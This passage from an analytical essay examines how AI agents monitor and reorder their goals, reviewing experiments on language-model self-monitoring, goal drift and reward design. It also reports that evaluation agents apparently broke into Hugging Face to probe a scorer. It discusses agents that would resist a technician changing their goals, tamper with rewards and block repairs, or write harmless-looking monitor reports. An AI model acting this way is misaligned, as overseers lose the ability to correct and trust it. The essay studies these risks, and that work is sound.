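| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces decisions based on the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, so a lack of information was not the main problem. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) interprets MIRROR as a case of monitoring without control. However, the instruction in the third condition produced a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0004), which suggests that models can use such information to some extent. When given only their scores, they may have assumed their goal was to answer as many questions as possible, in which case going ahead was reasonable. A model can fail to change course because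 of the goal it has adopted as well as because of poor self-regulation.

Wang concludes that outside control is the solution, but the 76% fall in confident failures is partly due to how they are defined. A component that the program takes away from the model cannot count as a confident failure, even if whoever receives it gets it wrong. The model would have handled 38.7% of the handed-over tasks successfully. With helpers who were right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than the fall in confident failures suggests.

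Wang's preprint has other weaknesses. It gives the highest failure rate without outside control as 93.7% in the text and 100% in a table. It also reports a "Knowing-Doing Index" that is negative for 13 of the 16 models, which supposedly means they know better than they act. But the formula subtracts the share of cases without a confident failure, so a model that never failed would get the lowest score. The comparison between the first two conditions doesn't depend on this index.

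Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. On problems without a clear structure, the models' traces contained less self-monitoring than people's. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning was still highly coherent when their answers were wrong. A trace can leave out what influenced an answer, so these findings describe what models write, which may not match what happens inside the network.

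Training can reward self-regulation directly. In *Metacognition as Reward* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues trained models to list the knowledge a problem requires, write a plan, and then answer. The reward is

R = (k + r)/n + a·(1 − λ·s) + c

Here n is the number of facts the problem requires, k is the number the model lists at first, and r is the number it recovers later. The value a measures how closely its reasoning follows its plan, s is 1 if it bypasses the plan to reach the answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct. The penalty λ was 0.3. A model that lists three of five facts, recovers one more, scores 0.9 for following its plan, does not bypass it, and answers correctly receives 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7.

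This training raised the average score of a 9-billion-parameter model on ten science and medical benchmarks from 64.6% to 67.6%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm. Some of the advantage may come from outside knowledge, because GPT-5.1 wrote the lists of required facts and a much larger model graded the responses. The training also rewards the model for regulating how it answers a question, while the goal is fixed by the question.

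### Drifting from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its instructions assign. Measuring it tests more directly how a model handles its objectives, because the experimenter knows the goal and can see whether the agent's behaviour still serves it.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests this with simulated investing. The agent's instructions give it a goal, and it later comes under pressure to pursue a competing one. Each available stock fits either the assigned goal or the competing one, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

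They score drift in two ways. An agent drifts through action if it buys stocks from the wrong group or saves money it should have invested in the right group. Some tests also give the agent a temporary goal as a step towards its main one. The agent drifts through inaction if it completes the temporary goal but doesn't sell the stocks it bought for that goal when it should return to the main one.

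The second score detects failures that the first would miss. For example, the delivery robot might have to clear a blocked corridor before it can deliver parcels, but carry on tidying once the corridor is clear. An investing agent could make only correct purchases after the temporary phase and still hold a large amount of the wrong stock. These failures resemble the human tendency to keep a goal for too long, although the cause may be different.

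Drift does not show that an agent has monitored its goals and decided to change them. The model may have lost track of an instruction far back in a long conversation, it may be repeating the pattern of its recent actions, or it may have compared the two goals and preferred the new one. All three could lead to the same purchases. Steady pursuit of the assigned goal is also ambiguous, because a model can follow an instruction without checking whether it is still doing so.

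An experimenter could separate some of these cases by asking the agent at intervals which goal it is pursuing. Asking in a copy of the conversation would keep the question from reminding the agent of its assigned goal. If the agent names the assigned goal while buying the wrong stocks, it is failing either to monitor its behaviour or to act on what it finds. If it names the new goal, its report at least matches its behaviour. The experimenter could then test whether monitoring helps by showing the agent a summary of its recent purchases and measuring whether it returns to the assigned goal.

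### Learning how the scorer works

During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident and judged that August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

If METR is right, the agents treated the scorer as a part of the world they could investigate, and put considerable effort into investigating it. They went further than the robot that learned to set off the scanner at the door, which could have found the trick by trial and error without representing the scanner at all. An agent that looks for information about a scorer needs some model of what produces its score, and some expectation that understanding it will be useful.

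The incident does not show why the agents wanted the information. An agent that cared only about its score would want to know how the scorer worked, but so would one that wanted to do the task properly and was unsure what counted as success. Whichever motive they had, the agents crossed a boundary they should have respected when they broke in.

A score in an evaluation is also not necessarily a reward in the sense used here, because a learning algorithm may never use it to change the agent. Agents that seek such a score may be carrying over a habit from training, where scores did determine rewards, or following the evaluation's instructions. The incident is not evidence that they had re-examined their top-level goals, as some people expect future models to do.

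A controlled experiment could distinguish an agent that wants a high score from one that wants to complete the task. The experimenter could build a scorer with a flaw that gives full marks for a useless result, then tell the agent exactly how the scorer works. An agent that wants a high score would exploit the flaw, while one that wants to complete the task would ignore it or report it. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with different tasks and wordings, since a single choice could just reflect how the agent understood its instructions.

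## Whether setting priorities requires self-monitoring

Language models can describe some of their goals but often fail to use information about themselves when choosing actions. A homeostatic robot acts on its needs without being able to describe them. Both set priorities to some extent, so it is unclear how much self-monitoring setting priorities requires. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What it monitors | What it can change | Who fixes the standard for ranking goals | Evidence |
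|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic learner | How far its internal variables are from their set points | Its actions and value estimates | The designer, through set points and exponents | Simulations that reproduce animal data |
| Robot that plans over its motivations | The state of each motivation and the rewards available | The order in which it serves them | The designer, through rewards and the planning period | A design with some tested parts |
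| Metacognitive loop | Whether rewards match its expectations | Its policy and how much it explores | The designer, through rewards | Simulations in a small grid |
| MIDCA | A trace of its own reasoning | Its goals and its model of its actions | The designer, through scores and permitted goal changes | Simulations with towers and gardens |
| Agent that chooses its reward function | How much better than expected each goal will turn out | Its goal, and so its reward function | The theorist, through a fixed formula | Theory only |
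| MAGELLAN | Its competence at each goal, and changes in it | Which goal it practises | The designer, through a fixed formula | Controlled experiments in one text environment |
| People in the fishing and token games | Their progress and the current offers | Which goal they pursue | The experimenter, through payment, plus the player's own bias towards staying | Controlled experiments with small groups |
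| Language models | To a limited degree, their tendencies, internal activity and likely success | Their answers and, very slightly, their internal activity | Developers, through training, and users, through instructions | Experiments that mostly don't concern goals |

The agents monitor very different things, but in each case people chose the standard for ranking goals, and the agent only supplies the numbers that go into it.

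### The argument for self-monitoring

The argument that setting priorities requires metacognition has four premises:

1. An agent with goals that it cannot pursue all at once needs a rule for ranking them.
2. A rule that adapts to circumstances must use information about how each goal stands.
3. This information concerns the agent's own goals and rewards.
4. Using it to regulate the pursuit of goals is metacognition.

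If all four are true, any agent that adapts its priorities has metacognition. The argument doesn't cover agents with a fixed ranking, which need no monitoring. The delivery robot could deliver parcels until noon, charge until one and visit the workshop every Friday, using only a clock. This would work as long as conditions stayed as the designer expected. If the worn wheel drained the battery by eleven, the robot would stop in a corridor an hour before it was due to charge.

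An agent needs some rule for ranking its goals, but the rule can be implicit in its choice of actions, as it is for the homeostatic learner. The information an agent needs to adapt can also be very simple. For example, a bell that rings when a customer is waiting could be enough to make the robot put deliveries first.

The argument therefore depends on whether such information is really about the agent, and whether using it amounts to metacognition.

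### What the information is about

The robot gets information about a customer from the bell and about its battery from the gauge. Both signals are relevant to its goals, but it can respond to them without representing any goal as its own. This is true even though the battery is inside the robot, because a designer can treat hunger or charge as part of the environment, as Gershman notes.

Some signals do track the agent's own learning. Gershman describes an agent that Schembri and colleagues built in 2007, in which several "experts" each learn a policy and a selector chooses which expert controls behaviour. During an exploratory "childhood", the selector's reward is the prediction error of the expert it has chosen, so it learns to give control to experts that are likely to improve. The selector can still do this just by maximising its reward, without representing the experts' goals or the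 fact that the errors are its own.

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan discusses a similar problem with tests on animals. An animal might have to touch the longest of nine lines, and it gets a reward for a correct answer and a time penalty for a wrong one. It can also opt out for a smaller reward. Rhesus macaques and dolphins can use this option well. They might have learned just to opt out when the two longest lines look alike, so researchers switch to new kinds of stimuli and check whether the animals still opt out at the right times.

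The psychologist Josef Perner objects that even this doesn't require self-awareness. The animal may just judge that the trial is difficult, much as a person judges that a room is hot. Both judgements depend on who makes them, but neither is about the one making it.

The delivery robot might likewise store "difficult" as a property of the ramp, next to its slope. An experimenter could test this by giving the robot a better driving policy without changing the building. Suppose the robot then easily climbs a ramp it had rated as difficult. If it treats difficulty as a property of the ramp, it will correct that rating and perhaps those of similar ramps. If it attributes the difficulty to its old policy, it should also become less confident in its ratings for tight corners and heavy doors. MAGELLAN updates related goals together because their descriptions are similar, as a map of task difficulty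 would.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, uses a much less demanding standard for metarepresentation, which is the representation of another representation, such as a belief about a belief. As *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* summarises Shea's account, a simple actor-critic system has a single estimate of the reward it can expect from a behaviour, and the prediction error indicates that this estimate is inaccurate. On this account, the robot's error of −3.6 when it found the corridor full of chairs would have been about its own estimate of 8.1, not about the chairs.

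If Shea is right, the information concerns the agent in almost every reinforcement learner, so this premise doesn't distinguish an agent that monitors its goals from one that only learns. A sceptic could also reply that the prediction error corrects the estimate without representing anything, as a float valve corrects the water level in a tank.

### Metacognition without thoughts about thinking

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) argues that an agent can monitor and control its thinking without representing its mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. It works through feelings such as uncertainty, which arise from cues such as how long it takes to retrieve a memory. Conceptual metacognition instead relies on beliefs about oneself, the task and the abilities the task requires.

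Some of Proust's evidence concerns decisions about whether to persist. In an experiment by Goupil and Kouider (2016), infants aged 12 and 18 months watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, they pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was in a hidden pocket they couldn't reach, so the researchers could measure how long they kept looking. Infants of this age cannot report how sure they are, but their search time varied with whether they had chosen the right box, as well as with the delay. If search time depended only on how strongly they remembered the location, it should have varied only with the delay.

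Kepecs and Mainen found something similar in rats, which had to identify the stronger smell in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward. The rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they tended to do so when they had probably chosen wrongly. The smell alone doesn't explain this, because the same mixture led to both right and wrong choices.

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers objects that researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. One is executive control, in which a process monitors and directs others, such as attention or memory search. The other is metarepresentation of one's own mental states. He recommends studying them separately and, to avoid confusion, calling neither metacognition.

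In his example, an animal sees an image on a screen and later decides whether to take a memory test. It can follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is the content of whatever image comes to mind. This rule is about the screen, not about memory. A person who follows the same rule may say they took the test because they could remember the image, but they didn't need that thought to make the choice.

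Carruthers uses this to make a prediction about people with autism or schizophrenia who have difficulty with metarepresentation. If their executive control is intact, they should still opt out at the right times, but their judgements of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. He knew of no test of this prediction when he wrote.

A broad definition also risks including too much. Langland-Hassan points out that if any process that monitors another counts as metacognitive, then so does swatting a fly, because the brain continually predicts and corrects its own processing during movement. Proust replies that metacognition is control by the whole agent, and that it applies to cognitive activities such as learning, remembering and seeking information. Someone about to jump usually wonders whether they can jump, not whether they know enough to jump. Metacognition also produces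 conscious feelings that the agent can act on or disregard, unlike the automatic corrections in movement.

This reply answers the objection that procedural metacognition is everywhere, but it also excludes most priority setting. Charging and delivering parcels are not cognitive activities, so choosing between them isn't metacognitive by Proust's criterion, however closely the robot monitors its battery. Deciding whether to practise the ramp again could qualify, because practice is a way of learning.

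The reference to conscious feelings is hard to apply to machines. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) leaves consciousness out of its definition for generative AI. Under this definition, a system has metacognition if it uses information about its own states, outputs and progress to manage what it generates next, and monitoring counts only if its result is available for later evaluation or control.

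But availability is a weak condition. The confidence score meets it because it was an input to the network, even though the policy ignored it. One of Xie's add-on modules also learned to score how predictable each layer of the network was, but these scores fail the condition because they were not available to the agent when it made decisions.

Proust adopts stricter criteria that the psychologist Robert Hampton proposed for animals. The animal must have a main task at which it sometimes fails, and a second behaviour that regulates how it performs that task and improves its results. Its decisions also must not depend on cues that an outside observer could use, such as features of the stimulus or the animal's own hesitation.

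MAGELLAN meets the requirements about performance, because choosing what to practise raised its success rate. But its estimator monitors the agent's competence without special access to the agent. It learns from descriptions of goals and records of past results, which an outside observer could use equally well.

### Goals about one's own thinking

In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) draws on work by Lange to set a much stricter standard for metacognitive control, defining it by the goal it serves. Someone looking for a coffee shop directs their attention and memory, but this is ordinary cognitive control because their goal is to find the shop. Someone trying to keep their attention on their breath has a metacognitive goal because it is about a mental process. The person must also be able to access the goal and state it as a proposition.

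Procedural metacognition doesn't meet this standard. A feeling of knowing can guide a search through memory, but people don't usually produce the feeling deliberately, and it has no propositional content that they could state.

By the same standard, most of the cases in the table are ordinary cognitive control. People in the fishing game want a full net. MAGELLAN becomes more competent, but it doesn't represent "become more competent" as a goal, because a formula selects what it practises.

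MIDCA comes closest to having metacognitive goals, because its goals include giving the object level an achievable goal and learning more about spraying, which concern the agent's own reasoning or knowledge. MIDCA adopts these goals only as steps towards something else, whereas Conway-Smith's glossary describes metacognitive goals as ends in themselves. But Conway-Smith also allows the goal of attending to one's breath to serve a further aim, such as a therapeutic effect, so it would be inconsistent to exclude MIDCA's goals because they serve a further aim.

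Conway-Smith's main thesis is that practice turns explicit metacognitive strategies into automatic routines. If this also applies to setting priorities, an agent might need explicit goals about its own thinking while it learns to rank its goals well, but much less once it has learned.

### Four grades of self-monitoring

The word "metacognition" covers too many abilities to settle the question by itself. It is more informative to ask which of four conditions an agent meets:

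- a signal about its goals affects its behaviour
- it represents its goals
- it can report them
- it can revise the standard by which it ranks them

| Case | Signal affects behaviour | Represents its goals | Reports its goals | Revises the ranking standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic learner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot that plans over its motivations | By design | Yes | No | No |
| Metacognitive loop | Yes | No | No | No |
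| MIDCA | Yes | Yes | Only in a trace that people can read | No |
| Agent that chooses its reward function | In theory | Yes | No | No |
| MAGELLAN | Yes | Yes, as text | Not tested | No |
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the games did not test this |
| Language models | Sometimes | Instructions, yes; trained tendencies, unclear | Partly | Not shown |

The homeostatic learner's set points describe target states, but they are part of its reward formula, and its policy does not take them as input. The table therefore lists it as having no representation of its goals.

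The grades are ordered from least to most demanding, but an agent can meet a later one without fully meeting an earlier one. For example, a language model may report a tendency but still fail to use information about its own performance, as Wang found when models had access to their own scores.

A self-report also doesn't require a separate faculty of introspection. Langland-Hassan suggests that people may learn a rule such as "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". A robot that could describe itself might similarly infer "I can't climb the ramp reliably" from "the ramp is difficult". On this view, the simple signal Perner describes is part of self-knowledge, even if it isn't self-knowledge on its own.

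No machine in the table has been shown to revise its ranking standard. MIDCA can replace a goal, and MAGELLAN's preferences change as it learns, but the rules behind these changes stay the same. A robot would revise its standard if it had always practised whatever it was improving at fastest, then concluded that customers' waiting times mattered more and started ranking all its goals by them, even unfamiliar ones. If its designer had scheduled the switch, the robot would still be following a fixed rule that included the schedule.

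The robot would presumably need a further standard to choose between the two rules, and that standard would stay fixed unless the robot could revise it too. Whether an agent has revised its standard therefore depends partly on where an observer draws the line between the standard and the process that changes it. A similar problem arises for people. In Gershman's example of having a baby, the parents' priorities may change without their judging that the old ones were wrong.

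### Choosing what to do and choosing what to practise

An agent can set priorities without representing itself or its goals, as the homeostatic learner does. To adapt, an agent needs information relevant to its goals, but an external signal such as a bell can provide it, so needing that information doesn't amount to self-monitoring. A more limited claim about competence still holds.

An agent choosing what to do now doesn't need a separate monitor even for its own competence. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery to door 14 but succeeds only half the time, while a delivery to door 3 earns 5 points and always succeeds. Ignoring discounting, each attempt is worth 5 points on average. An ordinary value learner can learn this from its rewards, because its value estimates already reflect its failures.

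The robot can't work out what to practise from these values. If practice could raise its success rate at door 14 to 90%, that delivery would be worth 9 points, while door 3 has no room for improvement. To see where practice would help, the robot needs to track its success rate, and how that rate is changing, separately from the size of the reward.

An agent needs information about its competence if it has to match its practice to its own progress, but it may not if it only has to choose its next goal. This information can also come from outside the agent. Some of the methods that Gaven and colleagues compared with MAGELLAN paused training to test the agent, and in Wang's study an outside program decided which tasks a model should hand over. Self-monitoring is necessary only if an agent has to direct its own learning and no person or outside program tracks its competence for it.

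## Predicting and controlling an agent that reorders its goals

An agent that directs its own learning changes what it works on as its abilities change, so its past choices may not predict its next one well. People who rely on such an agent need to know when it will switch goals and have a way to prevent switches they don't want.

### Predicting the next choice

Suppose the delivery robot always practises the goal on which its competence has changed most over the last 20 runs. It has just driven up the ramp 100 times in a row because it was improving there. An observer who has seen only these runs may infer that the robot has a fixed preference for the ramp. If the robot chooses the ramp independently on each run with a fixed but unknown probability, a standard estimate of the chance that it will choose the ramp on the next run is 101/102, or about 99%.

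But the robot's competence on the ramp has levelled off at 0.9. Its competence at reaching the workshop has slipped from 0.6 to 0.55 for lack of practice, and it still reaches the charger every time. The largest recent change is now at the workshop, so the robot goes there. What an observer can predict depends on what the observer knows:

| What the observer knows | Prediction for run 101 |
|---|---|
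| Past choices | The ramp |
| The ranking rule | Another goal once progress on the ramp stops, but not when or which |
| The robot's competence at each goal, now and 20 runs ago | Unclear, because the robot might prefer its best goal, its worst or the one that is changing |
| The rule and the competences | The workshop |

The observer therefore needs both the rule and the internal state it uses. Even with both, the observer may only be able to give the probability of each choice, because an agent such as MAGELLAN picks some of its goals at random. Predicting the fiftieth choice from now is harder, because the observer has to work out how each run will change the robot's competence. For Gershman's agent, the observer would also need the agent's forecast of how far each goal will exceed expectations.

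Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its basic versions assume that the reward function stays the same. This assumption fails for a robot that follows learning progress if the observer looks for a reward attached to places, such as the ramp. Including the robot's competence in the state makes the assumption hold, but observers can rarely see that competence.

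Watching a robot for longer doesn't always show how it chooses its goals. A robot with a timer that ends practice after 100 runs would have left the ramp at the same moment as the one that follows progress. An observer could tell them apart by resurfacing the ramp so that both robots start to fail there. The robot that follows progress would detect the change in its competence and return to practise, while the one with the timer would not.

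Past behaviour can mislead an observer even when an agent's goals haven't changed. In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini collected examples from reinforcement learning. In one, researchers trained an agent to gather apples in a grid full of monsters, where picking up shields protected it. When they moved the agent to a grid with no monsters, it kept collecting shields. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to go for the gem. Each agent's behaviour in training was consistent with two different goals, and observers could distinguish between them only by putting the agent in a new situation.

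### Language models that reason about their goals

A language model has no separate rule for ranking its goals that an observer could read. Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, researches alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. He argued in 2025 that the lack of a readable rule will matter more as models become better at reasoning.

Capable agents will reason about their goals because doing so is useful. An agent comparing products might sort the reviews into real and fake, then trace the purpose of the sorting back to judging a product, and from there to a user's request. Developers train agents to move between subgoals and larger goals in this way. Nothing in the reasoning itself requires the agent to stop at the user's request, so it could go on to consider why it follows requests.

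Second, the agent won't find a clear answer. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, to finish long tasks and to solve problems by reasoning. These aims can conflict, and the network contains no explicit ranking of them. Herd also lists seven sources of goals in a language model agent, including its original training text, instructions from developers and users, text planted by outsiders, and the agent's own chains of reasoning.

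Third, memory can preserve what the agent concludes. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a strange conclusion about its purpose in any given task. Over 10,000 tasks, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Without memory, the conclusion affects only that task. If the agent stores the conclusion as a belief, it can affect every later task, and if many copies share the same memory, it can affect them all.

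Fourth, the agent's conclusions are hard to predict, because asking how its goals would apply if it ran a company, or the world, means considering situations far outside its training. It might decide that "following instructions" means doing whatever earlier text suggests, which would let it write its own instructions. Or it might decide that preventing harm comes first and justifies forcing people to be safe. Herd proposes listing the plausible interpretations of a model's training and asking whether the intended one is more likely than all the others combined, and he suspects that it isn't.

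Herd doubts that ordinary training will prevent an agent from reordering its goals. An agent that changes its goal halfway through a task fails the task, so training discourages such changes. But once the agent stops making them during training, it gets no further correction, so what it has learned may be only just strong enough to prevent them in the situations it has met. Developers could also train a model not to think about its top-level goals, but Herd doubts that this would last in a model that has to reason well about everything except itself.

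One critic replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. The critic argued that developers have put so much computation into teaching models to follow instructions that a model may be equally unable to reason its way out of following them. Herd answered that hunger strikers stay hungry but act on a goal they adopted by reasoning. He added that an agent can be wrong about its own goals and still act on its mistaken belief. But in many places he replaced "changing" goals with "reinterpreting" them.

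Hunger strikers show that a stated goal can override a built-in one, but not that it often does. Hunger strikes are rare, and people who go on them usually have other strong motives. An agent trained to follow instructions would need some other motivation to keep acting on its new conclusion.

Herd also considered the objection that an agent has no reason to question its top-level goal. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. He replied that the robot still has a reason to find out what its goal means, because it may fail if it has misunderstood. This supports the idea that an agent would reason to clarify its goal, but gives less support to the claim that the result will be radically different. Another critic expected future models to behave much like present ones, with better average behaviour and more worrying exceptions. Herd agreed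 that this was a likely starting point, but he was concerned about what would happen once the agent began to reason and remember.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about goals changes them. The closest was a 2024 study of whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the larger goal. He also cited anecdotes, such as versions of GPT-4o that began to claim they were conscious and wanted to survive. In a single long session, he prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to think about its goals, and it produced many of his arguments, but only after substantial prodding. These cases show that models can state new goals after long conversations, but not that a model working alone would adopt them. The experiments on goal drift described earlier don't establish whether changes in behaviour come from reasoning. As a feasible test,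 one commenter suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals and seeing whether it settles on one over a very long session.

### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a more optimistic conclusion about agents that are built from language models and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. At each step, a program gives the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes the next plan. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started the day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking people to vote for him, which anyone who read his file could have predicted.

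Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design makes agents easier to direct as well as to predict. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the underside of a red brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the robot turned the red brick upside down. A designer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and a good model won't count turning the brick over as success. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate that language agents could reduce the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from about 10% to between 0.05% and 1.9%. These figures depend on their judgment of how much the design helps, and no measurement supports them.

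A file for the delivery robot might contain the sentences "deliver the parcels on board" and "visit the workshop this week". An observer who reads it learns part of the robot's internal state but not the ranking rule, because the order of the goals on a given day depends on the language model's weights. Adding the sentence "repairs come before deliveries if the wheel vibrates" would make the order easier to predict, as long as the model followed it.

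One worry is that the model may have goals that don't appear in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the file, where people could read it. The first argument is weaker now, because developers train models to act as agents on long tasks and often describe that role in the models' instructions.

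Written reasoning may also not reflect what produced the answer. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 favoured answers that the prompt had hinted at, and their written reasoning supported those answers without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not convinced that this would apply to newer models, because GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried similar prompts on it. They checked only one model, and informally, so their result is weak evidence about models trained since.

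Herd argues that memory allows a changed goal to last, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would let people see the change. Both can be true of the same agent if it stores its conclusions in plain sentences and acts on them. People would not see the change this way if the agent stored its conclusions as changes to its weights, or worded them so innocently that nobody recognised a new goal.

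### When an agent would protect its goals

An agent that can predict how its goals affect its behaviour may have a reason to change them or to prevent others from doing so. Everitt and colleagues (2016) analysed this for idealised agents that can rewrite their own utility function, which scores outcomes. They found that the agent's incentives depend on which utility function it uses to judge the future.

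Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each parcel and expects to deliver 10 today. It could rewrite its utility function to give itself 100 points for standing still all day. The table shows how three versions of the robot would judge the rewrite.

| How the robot judges the future | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have then | 10 | 100 | It rewrites the function |
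| By its present function, knowing that it would stop delivering | 10 | 0 | It keeps the function |
| By its present function, without realising that its behaviour would change | 10 | 10 | It is indifferent and may change the function by accident |

Only the second robot reliably protects its goal. It would also resist a technician who wanted to rewrite its utility function, which is useful if the goal is right and dangerous if it is wrong. These results concern agents that plan perfectly. Most of the agents described earlier could not behave like any of the three robots, because they don't represent their utility function as something that might change. MAGELLAN, for example, selects goals by a formula but doesn't predict what would happen if the formula were different.

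The neuroscience-based account in Byrnes (2026), *The technical alignment problem*, comes closer to agents that learn. Byrnes distinguishes whether an agent wants to obey the law from whether it wants to keep wanting to. If the agent has no initial view on the second question, he expects it to develop one, because an agent that reasons about means and ends comes to value whatever brings about what it wants. An agent that wants to obey the law would therefore come to value that desire, since the desire leads it to obey.

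By the same logic, such an agent would accept changes that serve its present goals. Suppose a technician offers to add a separate reward for a full battery. The robot predicts that with this reward it would run flat less often and deliver 12 parcels a day instead of 10, so it accepts. It now values charge for its own sake, and it will judge the next proposed change partly by how much charge it brings. A series of such changes could leave the robot with goals very different from its original one, even though it approved each change. A robot that could foresee the later changes might refuse the first.

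Byrnes thinks this creates a timing problem. Early in training, an agent's values are nearly random, but it is too incompetent to protect them. Later it may be competent enough to interfere with its training, and developers have to hope that by then it wants people to be able to correct it. He sees no realistic way to make it impossible for a highly capable agent to interfere.

### Tampering with the reward

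An agent could also interfere with the signal that shapes its goals, rather than change the goals directly. In reward tampering, often called wireheading, an agent manipulates the process that produces its reward. A robot that opens the scanner's software and writes in a reward of 1,000 is tampering, whereas one that sets off the scanner without delivering a parcel is exploiting a flaw in the reward.

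Byrnes points out that past rewards can never rule out a preference for tampering. If the robot received 10 points for each of 500 deliveries, "parcels are good" and "reward is good" both fit all the evidence. The two predict the same value for every delivery and differ only when the robot considers changing the software.

If the robot predicts perfectly how much reward each plan will bring, it will rate tampering above any honest delivery, and so it will tamper. If it underrates tampering, it will keep delivering parcels, but only because its value estimates are wrong. Byrnes concludes that designers need to prevent the particular update that would make tampering attractive, rather than aim for accuracy everywhere, but he doesn't claim to know how.

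An agent that knows about tampering with its reward may not want to do it. In another part of the same series, Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he knows would cause intense feelings but has never tried and does not want. A robot might similarly know that it could rewrite its reward but still estimate the value of doing so as near zero. One accidental success could raise that estimate. The robot might then realise that people would repair the software, and try to stop them so that the high reward would last.

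An agent that ranks goals by its own competence or progress could also try to corrupt the record that the ranking rule uses, much as Gershman's agent might gain from forgetting what it had learned. MAGELLAN has no direct way to do this, because its estimator is outside the set of goals it can choose.

### Goals that do not stay fixed

The reasoning about protecting goals assumes that an agent has definite goals, which learning agents often lack. Their value estimates start out random and keep changing during training, which is how the agents acquire goals.

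A goal can also lose its meaning as the agent learns more. Byrnes describes an agent that wants to do what its supervisor wants. At first it assumes the supervisor has one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people want contradictory things at different times, so its goal no longer determines what it should do. The agent has to reinterpret the goal, even though nobody has altered it. Byrnes compares this to a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing that heaven exists.

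People also dislike some of their own desires and try to change them, which an agent that only protected its present values would never do. Byrnes thinks these conflicts nearly always involve pride or shame about how others see us. If he is right, an artificial agent without similar social motives might have fewer such conflicts and protect its goals more consistently than people do.

Herd describes how an agent's flexible goals might become fixed. The agent may realise that its goals compete for time and that it could later abandon the ones it now considers most important. It would then have a reason to rank its goals and make sure it kept to the ranking later. Herd once hoped this would preserve the goals that developers had given the agent. He now thinks an agent would probably re-examine its goals before fixing them, so it might preserve a new interpretation of them instead.

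Some researchers would rather control how fast an agent's goals change than prevent them from changing. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving an agent metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind steers the agent towards goals that stay the same as it rewrites itself, while the other lets its goals change, but only gradually.

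The first kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process by which an agent revises itself, and let d measure the distance between two versions of the agent. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y)

for every pair of versions x and y, then repeated revision leads to a single version that no longer changes. Goertzel applies a probabilistic form of this to the whole system. In a much simpler case, suppose the robot gives deliveries a weight w between 0 and 1 and revises it each week by the rule F(w) = 0.5w + 0.3. Starting at 1, the weight goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and it eventually settles at 0.6. Starting at 0, it goes to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and also settles at 0.6.

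The robot's goals become stable, but the designer's starting weight has no effect on where they settle. A contraction guarantees that the goals stop changing, but whether they settle somewhere acceptable depends entirely on the revision process. A limit on the pace of change has a different weakness, which is that small changes can add up. A weight that can move by at most 0.01 per revision can still fall from 1 to 0 in 100 revisions. The limit gives people time to notice the change and intervene, but this helps only if somebody is checking and the agent allows the intervention.

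Goertzel also suggests combining the two metagoals, so that an agent lets its goals evolve in favourable conditions and holds them steady when it is very uncertain. He only sketches the proofs, and he says researchers could try the metagoals in early systems.

### Four points of control

Designers can intervene at four points in an agent that reorders its goals. Each one depends on an assumption that may not hold.

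| Point of control | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The set of permitted goals | Every way of pursuing a listed goal is acceptable | The agent reinterprets a goal or takes a harmful step towards it |
| The ranking rule | A separate rule exists and measures what people care about | The measure improves while the outcome doesn't, or nobody can find a rule to edit |
| Approval of each switch | Reviewers can see and judge switches in time | The agent changes its priorities without declaring a switch, or learns how to win approval |
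| Records of what the monitor reports | The reports reflect what determines the agent's choices | The reports carry no information, or the agent learns to write harmless ones |

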